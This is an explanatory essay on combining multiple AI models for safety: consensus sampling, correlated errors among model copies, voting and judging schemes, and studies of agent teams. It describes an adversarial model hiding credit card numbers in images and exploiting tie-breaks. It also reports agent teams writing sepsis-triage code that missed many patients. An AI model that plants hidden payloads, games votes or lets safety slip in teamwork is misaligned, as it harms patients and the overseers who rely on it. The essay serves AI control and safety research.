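Suppose two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain harmful output, and a third model always produces it. Picking a model at random would give the harmful output about a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 draws it just as often, but accepts it with probability equal to the average of the two smallest probabilities (one in a million) divided by the average of all three (about a third). This acceptance probability is about three in a million, so the chance of returning the output in any one round is one in a million.

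In general, the chance of returning y in a given round is the average of the s smallest probabilities for y. That is never more than the average over the s safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds shows that

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody needs to define in advance what counts as unsafe.

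The factor R reflects how much the remaining models can influence the result. Kalai and colleagues prove that, even if an adversary controls those models, the result is the same as if the adversary chose one of R outputs drawn from the safe models or forced the algorithm to give no answer. In Christiano's vote, an adversary could similarly break a tie between two good proposals in favor of the one with a hidden flaw.

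The algorithm answers often only if the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the average risk of the safe models.

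Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of a free-form answer, because two good models will rarely phrase a long answer the same way. Overlap is much easier to get on short answers with few options. The method also can't help when most models share a weakness, as they often do with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

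The main demonstration of consensus sampling used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources generated images normally, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It returned no image for 37% of the prompts when limited to one round, but returned one for every prompt when allowed four. However, the two normal sources were the same model, so their output distributions overlapped completely, unlike those of two separately trained models.

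If all k sources are copies of one model, every copy gives each output the same probability. The average of the s smallest probabilities then equals the average of all k, so consensus sampling always accepts its first sample. Its output therefore has the same distribution as a single copy's, and the risk is unchanged. Even random errors that a majority vote would remove are still there. For example, if each copy gets a yes-or-no question wrong 1% of the time, consensus sampling also gets it wrong 1% of the time.

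## What do experiments with copies of language models show?

The best-known test of whether redundant programs fail independently predates language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Individually, the programs were very reliable. In a million random tests, six never failed and the worst failed about 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. In some cases, several students had made the same mistake. For example, three points on a line can form an angle of 0° or 180°,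 and more than one program checked for only one of these.

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Running another copy of the same model takes no development work, but the copy is only useful if it adds information.

### The effective number of votes

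Suppose that N votes each have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation ρ. Their average then has variance σ²(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N. An average of M independent votes would have variance σ²/M. The two are equal when

M = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

This is the effective number of votes. It equals N when the votes are independent and 1 when they are identical. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes cannot raise the effective number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

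The formula describes how much the average varies, not how often a majority vote is wrong. For the model described earlier that errs 60% of the time on 1.67% of questions, the correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.6, so by the formula unlimited copies are worth about 1.7 independent votes. Their majority vote is still wrong more often than a single copy.

In this example, ρ is a correlation across questions. On any one question, the copies' errors can still be independent.

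### Thirty copies estimating the same quantity

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured both kinds of correlation in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 529 such questions in teams of 2 to 30 copies. The copies gave 2.51 million estimates before any of them received another's answer.

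Errors were measured in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. The team's answer is the geometric mean of its members' estimates, so the team's error is the average of its members' errors.

Each error has two parts. One is the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share. The other varies from copy to copy. Let μ be the model's average error over all questions, A the variance of the shared part across questions, and B the average variance of the part that differs between copies. If N copies are independent on each question, the expected squared error of their average is

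μ² + A + B/N.

Adding copies reduces only the last term. The correlation between two copies across questions is A/(A+B), and its median over the fifteen models was 0.906. At that correlation, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent votes.

On any given question, however, the copies were almost independent. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the shared part, the correlation between teammates ranged from −0.010 to 0.032, depending on the model. Real teams of thirty were also about as accurate as simulated teams whose members' answers were drawn independently. The copies erred together because the model tended to be wrong in a particular direction on each question.

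Averaging the estimates of thirty copies reduced the average error by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If each estimate had been as likely to be too high as too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the typical crossover at about two million. This pattern explains only about 17% of the variance in the shared part of the error, and mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either. In four models, raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is) from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the estimates but changed the team's error by at most about 1%.

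Debate didn't help much more. In teams of five, each copy received its teammates' answers and revised its own, twice. Disagreement within the teams fell by 93%, and for most models at least three of the five copies ended up with the same number on at least half of the questions. The shared part of the error hardly changed. Together, averaging and debate made the answers 2.1% more accurate than a single copy's, but required fifteen answers to each question instead of one. Copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Agreement after a debate was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on discussion to produce agreement, as Christiano's does.

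Averaging works better when copies disagree more. On a separate set of 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, the correlation was lower, at 0.763, and one model's error fell by 21.7%, but the median model still improved by only 2.1%.

All these models were fairly small, and none used extended reasoning. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) found a similar problem in both a small model and a larger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models predicted how American survey respondents had voted in three presidential elections. About 85% of the predictions were right, but for some demographic groups the predicted vote share was off by ten points or more. Asking the model several times about each voter and taking the majority answer did not reduce these errors.

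### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies of one small model worked almost perfectly on a different kind of task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a voting system called MAKER that made every move correctly.

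MAKER uses a new copy of gpt-4.1-mini for each vote on each move. The copy receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other.

To see how reliable this is, suppose a copy gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k)(1−p)^w. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1−p)/p)^k times as large. Since this ratio is the same for every sequence, it is also the ratio between the total chance of a wrong decision and the total chance of a right one. The right answer therefore wins with probability

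1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting all s steps right is this expression raised to the power s. If a copy errs once in a thousand steps, a single run has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

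This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. As a check, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a random sample of 10,000 steps and found no step on which both runs were wrong. This rules out the kind of widespread shared error seen with the Fermi questions, but the sample is too small to rule out a few very hard steps. Suppose that one step in 100,000 was so hard that the model always got it wrong. The full puzzle would contain about ten such steps, any of which would make the solution wrong, but a sample of 10,000 would include none of them about 90% of the time.

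The full run did reveal some shared errors. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more steps when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Such answers were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and those longer than about 700 tokens (words or word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time. MAKER discards any answer that is over 750 tokens long or in the wrong format. Because such answers were rare, discarding them had little effect on the overall error rate, but it removed some of the cases in which both votes were wrong.

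The copies needed 18 votes to settle on the right answer for step 10,241. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, two copies read one of the pegs upside down and gave the same illegal move.

The puzzle suits voting because each step has one right answer, which the model nearly always finds, and the system can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. The strategy in the prompt reduces each move to a simple rule. On every other turn, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and on the remaining turns, it makes the only legal move of another disk. Fermi questions also have one right answer, but the models came within a factor of about three of it on only 12–34% of the questions.

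MAKER did not have to devise the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from finding one, and they mostly leave finding one to future work. In early experiments, a version that also voted on how to divide up a problem multiplied five-digit numbers without error and without additional training. Multiplication, too, has a single right answer that is easy to compare.

### Do different models or prompts help?

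Different models can also share errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

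At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group as a whole knows the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The comparison with the best single model is more informative and suggests that anyone who knows which model is best should use that model alone.

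Fortuna and Bertalanič reached a similar result on Fermi questions. Single estimates from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two copies of the same model. At those correlations, thirty estimates would be worth 1.65 and 1.1 independent estimates, respectively. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures of models was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

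Another option is to give each copy a different prompt. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Eight copies of the model gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Nitarach then replaced some of the prompts with others that told the model, for example, to begin with small cases or to work backwards. Three such mixtures solved 40, 40 and 38 problems, which is within the normal variation between runs. Each of the three alternative prompts in the mixtures, used alone, scored slightly below the original prompt's average, so any benefit from variety had to make up for less accurate voters.

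The choice of model mattered much more. Eight copies of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved only 31 problems on average. Increasing the number of copies to 32 lowered the score to 26, because the competition had a fixed time limit and each copy had less time to work.

Voting can also fail to pick a right answer that some copy has found. According to figures from the competition's organizers, twenty attempts by gpt-oss-120b included at least one right answer on about 45.5 of 50 problems, while Nitarach's best score with voting was 42. A judge that reads the reasoning might close part of this gap. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that finds the points where the agents' arguments diverge and compares the next few steps on each side. On average, it was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate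 than majority voting. On one set of school mathematics problems, it chose the right answer in 65% of the cases where most agents were wrong but at least one was right. A simpler judge that compared complete answers did no better than voting. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues trained the judge on disagreements where they knew which side was right.

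### Copies as judges

Christiano's scheme depends on copies being able to judge each other's work, because benign agents have to recognize a bad proposal. Li and Hai (2026) studied this kind of judgment in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item several times, so the data show how similar its copies' errors are.

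Li and Hai found that copies of one model judged almost identically. They assume that each judge gives a proposal a hidden score and approves it if the score falls below a cutoff, and they estimate the correlation between two judges' scores. For two copies of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote among three copies lowered their measure of loss, which combines wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, by only 0.001. So in a vote like Christiano's, if one benign copy mistakes a bad proposal for a good one, a second copy will usually make the same mistake.

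Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Li and Hai derive a limit on what voting can achieve in a simplified model where all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. If each is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote among unlimited judges is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For judges who are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 14%, compared with 20% for a single judge. Independent judges would bring it to zero.

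Correlation also weakens stricter voting rules. Suppose five judges each approve a quarter of bad proposals, and a proposal needs approval from all five. If the judges were independent, about 0.1% of bad proposals would get through. With a correlation of 0.6, about 5% would.

The choice of voting rule still matters. The vote should require more approvals when approving a bad proposal is worse than rejecting a good one, and fewer when the opposite is true. Li and Hai estimated the judges' error rates on half of the items and tested the resulting rules on the other half. Choosing the number of approvals according to how bad each error is reduced the loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority, even when they treated the judges as independent. Accounting for the correlations raised the total reduction to about 16%.

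### Misbehavior in teams

The experiments so far concern mistakes about facts, puzzles and judgments, but reliability amplification is meant for misbehavior, which may follow a different pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether a team of agents acts as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and saving money.

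Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The gap did not carry over consistently to other tasks. On a task to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

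These teams divided the work instead of voting, and none of the agents was adversarial. The results are therefore more relevant to capability amplification, which also splits a task among copies, than to Christiano's vote. They do not show how often two copies misbehave on the same input, so they cannot be used to estimate ρ.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent tended to keep to its own part of the program. This is often sensible, but it meant that no agent took charge of the safety of the whole program.

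A group chat reduced this problem somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but did not help consistently elsewhere. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and appoint one programmer to enforce them, with the power to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams of all five models back to the level of a single agent. On the news recommender, it came close for four of the five, but teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.
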